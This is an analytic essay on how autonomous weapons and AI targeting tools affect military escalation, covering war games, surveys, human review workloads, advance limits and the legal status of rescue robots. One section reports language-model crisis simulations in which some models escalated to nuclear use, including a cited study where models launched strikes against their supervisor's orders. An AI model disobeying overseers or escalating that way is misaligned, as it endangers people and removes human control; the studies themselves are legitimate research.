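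Both experiments tested only Americans, and nobody played Katunia, so no team had to respond to its countermoves. The aircraft was unarmed, and its owner had not attacked anyone. Lin-Greenberg also ran a separate war game, where players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation. The experiments therefore support the claim that a government reacts more mildly to losing a single drone, but they do not show that a long series of such losses is safe.

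### The RAND game with machines on both sides

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a game for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which both sides had large autonomous forces. China faced the United States and Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of the moves:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for supporting decisions. This had little effect.
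2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft.
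6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine. These were the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American players said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, however, the United States and Japan, which had mostly kept decisions with humans, were the first to kill people. They sank the submarine after losing a cargo ship and aircraft with nobody aboard. China may have considered its attacks low-risk because they killed no one. The game suggests that losing machines can stop being harmless once the losses add up, or once they threaten something as important as a country's shipping.

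RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the losses, as was mostly true of the United States and Japan in the game. It judged escalation very likely when machines make the decisions and people take the losses, which was closer to China's position. If autonomous systems were widespread, machines would make many of the decisions and take many of the losses. The risk of escalation would then presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, but a single game can't show where.

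The same players also never played a second game with ordinary crewed forces, so it is impossible to say how much of the escalation came from autonomy. Players facing an aggressive China in a deterrence scenario might well start shooting with any equipment. Some of the confusion also came from a central AI that chose to blockade a port, and such an AI is much closer to a machine commander than a narrow system is. The attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft are more relevant to the assumption made here.

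RAND's players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. China did not visibly react to this in the second move. A rival may find it hard to see how much autonomy a ship's software has, so the signal may go unnoticed. RAND also thinks machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

### Surveys ask the owner's public, not the victim's

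Most survey experiments on autonomous weapons ask people what they think of their own country's weapons. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy a system had and measured trust in the system, support for using force, and how much people blamed the drone's operators when a mistake killed civilians.

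Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers told some respondents about the risk that a weapon would misidentify its target, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk. The type of enemy made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

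These results could help predict whether voters would let a government buy or use such weapons, and whom they would blame for an accident. They are little help in predicting escalation, which depends on the country that was hit. If a foreign drone sank a naval boat after software chose the target, people in the boat's home country might see the attack as an accident and want less retaliation. They might also be angrier because the drone's owner had let a machine kill their sailors. Lin-Greenberg's survey doesn't test this either, because it asked respondents about losing an aircraft to a missile that people fired on purpose.

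In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, its nuclear-armed rival, without killing anyone. India admitted the mistake two days later and called it a technical malfunction. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. This is encouraging, although the missile was not choosing targets and the outcome might have been different if it had hit a town.

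### Language models as leaders and advisers

In a separate set of simulations, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. The best known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for steps that calm a conflict to 60 for nuclear use. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, they describe the models' behaviour as escalatory and hard to predict. All five models are now several generations old.

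Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two ways to reduce this behaviour. They ran a simplified version of the same game with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, asking the model to think about ways to calm the conflict before it acted cut the score to 2.76.

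The added instruction, which was less than 50 words long, substantially reduced the average escalation score on the last day, from 11.1 to 6.5, but escalation still grew during the game. Nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation to zero. However, ten simulations with eight countries each give only 80 chances, so if the countries are treated as independent, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.04, about half the original. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

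Tests of newer models have not settled the question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published simulations in which three recent models, including GPT-5.2, played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

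One experiment suggests the opposite. In National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), people and an AI each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The people consistently escalated and showed they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This result may differ from the others because of the models, the instructions or the rules of each game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games to get more than anecdotal evidence. That seems right, since nobody knows whether a model that launches a nuclear weapon in a game would advise a real president to do the same.

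Little of this applies to a program that steers a boat or recognises a tank. A patrol drone's software isn't given a list of diplomatic and nuclear options or a national history to act out. It can still cause a crisis by mistaking a ferry for a warship. Lowering a language model's temperature setting would not prevent that mistake or fix a faulty seeker.

The simulations are more relevant to what happens after the first shot. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer who gives data on Russian troop movements to a language model and asks it for options. An officer could do the same after a drone sinks a ship. If the model tends to suggest harsh responses and the officer tends to accept them, each incident is more likely to escalate, even though the drone itself is no more dangerous.

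### From one lost drone to a crowded sea

The best-supported finding is that governments respond less strongly to losing one machine than to losing a crew. It is much less certain that this holds when a government loses its tenth machine in a month.

Suppose a government ignores one or two lost drones in a month but retaliates if it loses three or more. If losses happen independently, at an average of *m* a month, the chance of at least three in a given month is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

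| Average losses a month | Chance of three or more in a given month | Chance that this happens at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 1 | 8% | 63% |
| 2 | 32% | 99% |

When drone losses rise tenfold, from an average of 0.2 to 2 a month, retaliation in a given month becomes about 280 times as likely. An experiment with a single lost drone would show no retaliation at any of these loss rates. If the drones shared a fault or an enemy jammed many at once, losses would cluster, which would make three in a month more likely when losses are rare on average.

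A real government might not have a fixed limit, because it could get used to losing drones and tolerate more losses, as Russia and Ukraine have done during their war. That war is a poor guide to a peacetime crisis, though, because countries already at war have much less room to escalate. The RAND game is some evidence for a limit, because in it the United States and Japan decided that China had gone too far only after several attacks on machines.

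Lin-Greenberg's findings apply least well to cases where an autonomous weapon kills people on the other side. None of the drones in the real cases above killed people on the other side by mistake, and players in the experiments never had to respond to such deaths.

### The experiment that is missing

No published war game seems to have had two live teams command rival fleets whose software reacts to the other side's, and then compared the result with crewed fleets in the same crisis. Several games have tested parts of this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) added remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial board game, but studied how well they fought. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026)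 describes a game about underwater drones near Taiwan, which also focused on their military usefulness and found them helpful but not decisive.

The missing experiment would have two teams set rules for their patrol drones and then watch the fleets meet over several simulated days. The researchers would decide at random whether the first incident destroyed a drone or killed a crew, and whether an officer ordered the shot or the software fired automatically. The team that was hit would not know whether an officer had ordered the shot, and the other team could claim a malfunction, truthfully or not. Some games would have one incident and others a dozen. The researchers would mainly measure how often the team that was hit retaliated with force, and whether the other team then did the same.

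This would take far more people than earlier games. If 30 percent of teams retaliated in one condition and 60 percent in another, researchers would need about 40 games per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With two teams of four in each game, a single comparison would require about 640 players. A survey would be a cheaper start. Researchers could tell officers in several countries that a foreign patrol drone had sunk one of their boats and killed eight sailors, and vary only whether a person or the software chose the target.

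## What pushes armed forces to hand decisions to machines

Several pressures make armed forces more likely to let software choose targets: broken radio links, attacks too fast for a person to answer, a shortage of operators, fear that a rival will delegate first, and the habit of measuring success by speed or by the number of targets struck. Armed forces can delegate the choice by policy, or in practice when officers approve whatever the software recommends. If a foreign drone sinks a government's boat, that government may care whether an officer or the software chose the target.

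### Lost links and incoming missiles

When jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, the drone can give up the mission, finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen, or look for a target by itself. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy. It adds that mistakes are also most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back.

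A drone that loses its link needs to search for a target only if the pilot has not already found one, so the risk of losing the link supports less delegation than it might seem to.

Fast attacks can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, which will hit in 67 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, she has time to approve only three. Armed forces have therefore for decades used defences that can fire by themselves, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot. ARI points out that engineers can trace the cause of an accident much more easily in these older systems, which follow fixed rules, than in software that has learned from examples.

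AI can also speed up people's work without making their decisions for them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (November 2026), by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports a general's claim that AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The pilot still decides what to do with the warning. Speed is a good reason to delegate a decision only if the decision itself takes too long. This is true of missile defence, and perhaps of an attack on a mobile launcher that is about to move, but not of an attack on a fixed target such as a bunker.

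### Too few people

According to CSIS, a single strike with a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six people. Each drone needs a pilot. The crew also includes someone to watch the sensors and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide whether to attack.

Of these jobs, only the pilot's has to grow with every extra drone, so software that flies the aircraft probably saves the most labour. The commander's decision takes little of the crew's time. The shortage of people is therefore a good reason to automate flying but a weaker one to automate the choice of target, at least until one commander directs so many drones that her decisions delay the rest of the work.

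CSIS also cites the resources needed to rescue downed crews as a reason to keep people away from the front altogether. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

Software has cut the number of people at headquarters too. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that an American corps with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff had in the 2003 Iraq war. This saves a lot of work but removes most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

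### Fear of a rival, and counting targets

A state can fear that a rival will delegate first even when it doesn't expect an attack, so this fear is different from the pressure to strike first. How strong the fear should be depends on what a state gains by delegating. If a force that delegates beats one that doesn't, each state does better by delegating regardless of what the other does, and both may end up with faster weapons and no advantage. If delegating helps only against a rival that has already delegated, both could keep people in charge as long as each trusted the other to do the same. They would find this hard to check, because the difference between delegating and not delegating lies in software.

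American officials' fear of falling behind rivals is well documented. ARI describes two successive US administrations treating military AI as a race in which moving slowly is riskier than moving before the safety questions are settled. It is much less clear how far ahead any rival is, since CSIS contradicts itself on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems.

The habit of counting targets has received less attention than the other pressures. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, which the US called *Epic Fury*, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said they had met their military objectives in under 40 days. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November,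 Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

A target count also gives reviewers an incentive to approve doubtful targets. An officer who rejects one lowers the day's total by one, and the total doesn't reflect any deaths she may have prevented. This can lead her to check less carefully even if nobody orders her to.

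### When approval becomes a formality

An officer's approval is a formality if she would have given it whether the recommendation was right or wrong. If 120 alerts arrive each hour and each takes 60 seconds to review, there are two hours of work every hour, so the job needs two officers.

Suppose only one person reviews the software's recommendations. Ten percent of them are wrong, and a full 60-second check catches three out of four of the wrong ones. When more recommendations arrive than she can check, she approves the rest unread.

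| Alerts an hour | Seconds available for each | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 30 | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 720 | 5 | 72 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 100 | 4.5 | 95.5 |

The reviewer can check at most 60 recommendations an hour, so she catches the same number of mistakes in every row of the table. At 60 recommendations an hour she stops most of the mistakes, but at 1,000 she stops fewer than one in 20, even though a person has formally approved every target.

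The last two rows correspond to real proposals. ARI wants a law that guarantees a person at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds would let an officer stop an obvious error, such as a strike on her own position, but not discover that a database entry was ten years old. The rate of 1,000 an hour comes from NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, which describes an ambition for soldiers and software to sort that many objects into friend and foe. Checking each object fully at that rate would take 17 officers.

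Even 60 alerts an hour is too many for one officer if they arrive unevenly. If alerts come at random and each check takes 60 seconds, the average wait is two minutes at 48 alerts an hour and nine and a half minutes at 57. A commander watching a launcher drive away will want shorter checks long before the officer is constantly busy. The officer will also get tired. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) suggests treating judgement as a resource that can run out.

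### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The clearest evidence of people making the decision comes from Ukraine, where a typical strike crew still includes a commander. There are no public figures on how often these commanders reject the advice of software such as Delta.

Accounts of how Israel has used AI in Gaza disagree. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets, and Lavender searches databases for suspected fighters. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to review each of Lavender's suggestions. In 2024 the Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as militants and called its systems tools for analysts. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Republic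 World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives Lavender a false positive rate of 10 percent, but the brief news item doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

Both versions describe delegation to software, in practice if operators had only seconds to approve each name, and by policy if commanders decided beforehand how high the software's confidence score had to be. In the second case, the choice of threshold mattered more than any single approval. At a 10 percent error rate, a list of 1,000 names would include 100 people who should not be on it.

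On Iran, officials have spoken positively about AI but given little detail. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. According to NDTV, a Central Command spokesman said the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". NDTV adds that people still pulled the trigger. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

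The pace of the strikes doesn't show that approval was a formality, because the number of people who checked the targets is unknown. With more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a single officer would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty officers working in parallel would have had almost half an hour. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war.

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. This is weak evidence about how strikes are reviewed, because Palantir sells the software and planning a strike isn't the same as approving it. Still, the claim is worrying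 if it is roughly right.

The worst known mistake of the war was the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the war's first day. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Democracy Now! says more than 170 people died. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and until it does, it is impossible to say whether a reviewer had too little time, had the wrong data, or ignored a correct warning.

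*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, and reports that harm rose after its introduction. The rise could have had other causes.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The officer in the example approves mistakes because she has no time. Automation bias could make her approve them even when she has enough.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.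 The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing.

People who knew the least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

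These figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they were misled, since some switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The estimate for the best-informed participants is also uncertain, because few people were near the top of the scale and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

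In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and the cadets 3.9 percent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. In those, the researchers used a model to estimate that the public had an 18 percent chance of following the advice and the cadets 8 percent.

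The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the cadets' much better practice scores (77 percent correct against 52) and greater knowledge of AI. Military training may explain it, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that. The two surveys took place three years apart, one covered a single country and the other nine, and cadets are not a random selection of young people. A more useful sign is that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

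The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of software. This figure is doubtful because it probably includes people who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. The researchers say they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 rounds for cadets nearly equal the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

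Experience with a particular machine may work against training. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time, so better software can make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

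Conditions in both experiments differed from those of a long night in a targeting cell. Participants assessed only ten aircraft, their mistakes killed nobody, and they gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Officers who use recommendation software usually see its answer first, which probably makes it harder to think independently. Researchers could test this by giving serving officers several hundred cases in a shift, with a few planted errors, and showing half of the officers the recommendation only after they had chosen.

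### The case for speed

CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." On this view, a force learns how autonomous systems fail, and improves them, by using them, so one that waits will have to learn in the middle of its next war, against an enemy with years of practice. People also die during the delay because they keep doing dangerous jobs that machines could do.

This is a strong argument for experiments but a weaker one for delegating lethal decisions now. CSIS itself wants the experiments done in American training and exercises, with systematic analysis after each mission. A force doesn't learn much from combat unless someone finds out what the weapon hit and why. If it only counts its strikes, it may become faster without becoming better. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not who decides but "whether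 anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers rarely supply them.

### Control through limits set beforehand

Some researchers think people can keep control without approving each attack. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares a commander to a patient who writes down which treatments she wants in case she later can't decide for herself. The commander would sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system, and would be responsible for what it did within the directive's terms.

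Under Devitt's proposal, commanders would prepare by working with the system in simulation. There, engineers would slow down very fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people could examine each step, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrols that last for weeks, so that people stayed alert. This lets people think carefully before combat begins. The method would also suit the missile defence that has to deal with eight missiles in 67 seconds, where a person can do little except decide beforehand. Devitt does not say what the limits should be.

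A directive might allow the patrol drone to attack one type of armed speedboat for six hours in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. Wood and Rebera warn that if nobody understands how the software recognises a boat, the commander may not know which mistakes are possible, so she can't write limits that exclude them. This is a serious problem for the limit on target type, which works only if the software recognises the type correctly. The limits on area and time are more robust, because they restrict where and when the drone can do harm even if it fails in a way nobody foresaw.

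### The case for a person judging each attack

Ramos thinks no list of limits can replace a soldier's judgement in close combat. His example is a figure at a second-floor window who could be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. A soldier considers what the person is doing, what has happened in the street and what the neighbours are doing, while software compares the image with patterns it has learned. Wood and Rebera add that there can be good reasons not to attack a lawful, correctly identified target, and that nobody can train a system on all of them.

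Ramos's own mistake in Afghanistan shows that judging each attack doesn't prevent disasters. But it meant that Ramos knew at once that the decision had been his, and he told his commander so.

The main practical difficulty with the rule is the time that checks take. If a proper check takes a minute, an officer can approve at most 60 attacks an hour, so an armed force that takes the rule seriously has to hire more reviewers or attack less often. Supporters might welcome fewer attacks. The rule can't work for a ship under attack by eight missiles, and a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target has to come home. The rule is much more reasonable for planned strikes on buildings, where the urgency often comes from headquarters rather than the enemy.

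### Do advance limits survive pressure?

Limits that commanders set in advance help only if they are still in force when the fighting gets worse. An enemy can interfere with some of them. For example, a drone must determine its position to stay within a permitted area, so false satellite-navigation signals can send it outside that area without the commander's knowledge. A time limit is harder to defeat because the drone can carry its own clock.

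The commander may be the greater danger to the limits, since each of the five pressures gives her a reason to loosen them. If jamming is heavy, she may let the drone search for longer. If she has few staff, she may copy the last directive without rereading it. If she fears the rival's drones or has to report more targets, she may widen the area or accept less certain identifications.

Changes that don't look reckless individually can together make mistaken attacks much more frequent. Suppose the drone comes across one civilian boat per 100 square kilometres each hour, and mistakes one in 100 of them for a target. In its original area of 100 square kilometres, it meets six civilian boats in six hours, so it attacks one by mistake in about every 17 missions. If the commander doubles each side of the area and extends the patrol to 12 hours, the drone meets 48 civilian boats and attacks one by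 mistake in about every two missions. If she also accepts less certain identifications, and the error rate doubles to two in 100, the drone makes an average of about one mistaken attack per mission, 16 times the original rate.

The second Patriot shoot-down of 2003 is a warning that crews may drop a limit on automation at the first alarm, when it is needed. In Scharre's account, the battery was on standby, a precaution adopted after the first shoot-down, but the crew took it off standby when a false missile appeared on its screen.

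Limits would probably last longer if the commander under attack couldn't loosen them alone. The rules could require a headquarters outside the fight to approve any wider area or lower standard for identifying targets, and the software could restore the original limits after a few hours unless someone renewed the change. But that headquarters may fear the same rival and report the same target counts, and it may be unreachable when the link is down. To test how much outside approval matters, an exercise could have commanders write limits a week before a simulated crisis, then let some change them during the crisis on their own authority and others only with outside approval. Researchers would compare how far each group widened its limits and how many civilian boats its drones attacked.

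## Rescue, supply, surveillance and target lists: what weapons rules leave out

People most easily accept autonomy in unarmed machines that do jobs that would otherwise endanger a crew. The assumed future has many such machines, which search for survivors, carry supplies or watch a coast. Rules for autonomous weapons mostly don't apply to them, or to much of the software that helps officers choose targets. But an unarmed machine can still cause an incident, and software written for a rescue can later help with an attack.

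### 176 aircraft for two airmen

The pilot and weapons officer of the F-15E that Iran shot down in April 2026 landed miles apart in hostile territory, and US forces rescued them separately. According to the Department of War's official account, *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran* (2026), 21 aircraft took part in the first mission, which picked up the pilot, and the 155 that CSIS counts took part in the second. NDTV's *7 Locations, 176 Aircraft, 45 Hours* gives the total for both.

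Only 13 of the 155 aircraft were rescue aircraft, according to Military Times' *The rescue mission that brought 2 F-15E Strike Eagle crew members home* (2026). The others included four bombers, 64 fighters and 48 refuelling tankers. Many of the 155 flew as decoys to make Iranian search parties look in the wrong places. Ynet Global's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026) reports that 92 American troops went in to rescue the weapons officer, who had evaded capture for two days with several fractures.

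The rescuers took serious risks. An A-10 pilot ejected from his damaged aircraft over Kuwait, and US forces blew up two transport planes that were stuck in soft ground. The Department of War repeats Donald Trump's statement that the first rescue caused no casualties, but Military Times reports that gunfire wounded crew members on a rescue helicopter, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed. Trump also said that some of his military advisers had preferred not to launch the second mission.

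US forces lost more than a dozen MQ-9 Reaper drones in the same war, and none had a crew to rescue. This is probably the best argument for taking people out of strike aircraft. A pilotless rescue helicopter would save much less, because rescue aircraft were only about 8 percent of the second force. A commander might send it in with fewer escorts because she could accept losing it on the way there, but she would want a full escort once the airman was aboard.

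Military Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that remotely piloted Reaper drones flew over the weapons officer during the rescue and fired on Iranian forces that came close. Rescue beacons and the CIA helped locate the officer, and special forces retrieved him. None of these accounts describes a machine that found or picked up either man by itself.

### Ground robots that carry the wounded

CSIS lists casualty evacuation among the jobs that drones now do in Ukraine, along with supply, laying mines and clearing them. A ground robot used for evacuation is typically a low cart on wheels or tracks, with a stretcher or an armoured box. Someone in a shelter drives it using its cameras. Soldiers near the casualty load him, or he climbs in himself, and nobody treats him on the way. Like most drones in the war, these robots need a continuous link to an operator, so most of these evacuations are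 remotely controlled rather than autonomous.

In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion reported that an armoured robot had brought out a wounded soldier who had been cut off for 33 days. Earlier attempts had failed, and the robot hit a mine during the successful one but kept going. A single rescue is weak evidence of how often robots succeed, especially since armed forces are more likely to publicise a rescue than a failure. No reliable success rate seems to have been published. Calculating one would require the number of trips, of robots lost on the way out, and of casualties who died on the way back.

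Robots could be worth using even if they fail more often than crewed vehicles. Suppose a wounded soldier will die unless a vehicle fetches him, and a hit on a vehicle kills everyone aboard. An ambulance with three medics has an 85 percent chance of surviving each leg of the trip, and a slower robot has a 70 percent chance.

| | Chance of saving the soldier | Expected deaths among medics |
|---|---|---|
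| Ambulance with three medics | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% | 3 × 0.28 = 0.83 |
| One robot | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 0 |
| Robot, with a second if the first is lost on the way out | 49% + (0.3 × 49%) = 64% | 0 |

The ambulance is more likely to save the soldier, but on average it loses more lives than it saves. A single robot fails more than half the time but is still the better choice on these numbers. On a quiet road where the ambulance has a 99 percent chance of surviving each leg, the medics should go, because they face little risk and can treat the soldier.

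More autonomy would help a robot carrying a casualty most when jamming cuts its link to the driver. The robot could then retrace its outward route by itself, which is much easier to program than choosing a target. A mistake could still kill the casualty, but the other side would be unlikely to see it as an attack.

### Seizures at sea

Unarmed machines can cause an incident by being where a rival doesn't want them. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The glider was measuring water temperature, salinity and other properties, and an American survey ship was about to collect it. The United States demanded the glider back. China said it had picked up the object to protect shipping, and returned it after five days.

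Iran seized American sea drones twice in 2022. On 29 August, a Revolutionary Guard ship began towing a Saildrone, an unarmed boat that runs on wind and solar power, in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone about four hours later. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate took two more Saildrones in the Red Sea. Two American destroyers responded, and Iran gave the drones back the next day. Iran called the drones a danger to shipping.

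None of these seizures led to fighting, which fits the evidence that governments react mildly to losing a machine. But in both Iranian cases, the attempt to recover an uncrewed boat brought crewed warships close to each other, and a mistake could have killed sailors. A navy with thousands of such boats couldn't send a destroyer after each one, so it would have to either accept more seizures or arm some of its boats, which would make the unarmed ones look more threatening.

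A rival state could argue that an uncrewed boat lacks a warship's immunity, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a military crew. The boat may still have immunity as a government vessel, but states could disagree about whether a small drone is a vessel at all.

### When a rescue looks like an attack

Suppose a storm sinks a fishing boat and the coastal state sends an unarmed drone across the sea boundary to look for survivors. The neighbour's radar operator sees a type of aircraft that sometimes carries a missile. Because he can't tell what this one is for, he may shoot at it.

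The F-15E rescue gives a rival good reason not to assume that a drone on a rescue mission is harmless. American aircraft flew to seven locations at once to mislead Iranian forces, and the Reaper drones that watched over the weapons officer also attacked people on the ground.

An unarmed drone can also contribute to an attack through its data link. If it sends a picture of a neighbouring state's coastal gun to an armed drone, which then destroys the gun, that state has good reason to treat the unarmed drone as part of the attack. The state may then start shooting at every drone of that type, including those that are only looking for survivors.

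Buying these systems together could make this confusion more common. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the US Army is to put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems, from resupply boats to artillery. Shared hulls, radios and software would save money but make the machines harder for an enemy to tell apart.

### What protects a medical transport

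The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armies to respect and protect transports of the wounded and of medical equipment. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 defines a medical transport as any means of transport that a party to the conflict controls and assigns exclusively to medical transportation. The definition doesn't require a crew, so a ground robot that only carries casualties can qualify. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, while the United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it.

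A robot's assignment to medical work can be temporary. A robot that takes ammunition to the front is a lawful target on the way out, but in principle it could be protected on the way back if it carries only casualties and its owner assigns it to nothing else for that trip. The owner would have to cover the red cross on the way out and display it on the return. A drone pilot who sees the robot at night is unlikely to know which trip it is on, so an army that wants the protection to work would do better to keep some robots for medical use alone.

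A transport loses protection if its owner uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after a warning has been ignored. Someone therefore has to be able to receive the warning and stop the transport, which is difficult if it is a robot operating alone because the enemy has jammed its link.

The protocol's rules for medical aircraft are stricter. They may not collect or transmit intelligence, or carry equipment meant for that purpose. They need the enemy's prior agreement to fly over enemy-held territory, and they must obey an order to land for inspection. A medical drone would need a radio to receive such an order and software or an operator to carry it out. Its navigation camera would also be hard to distinguish from one meant for collecting intelligence.

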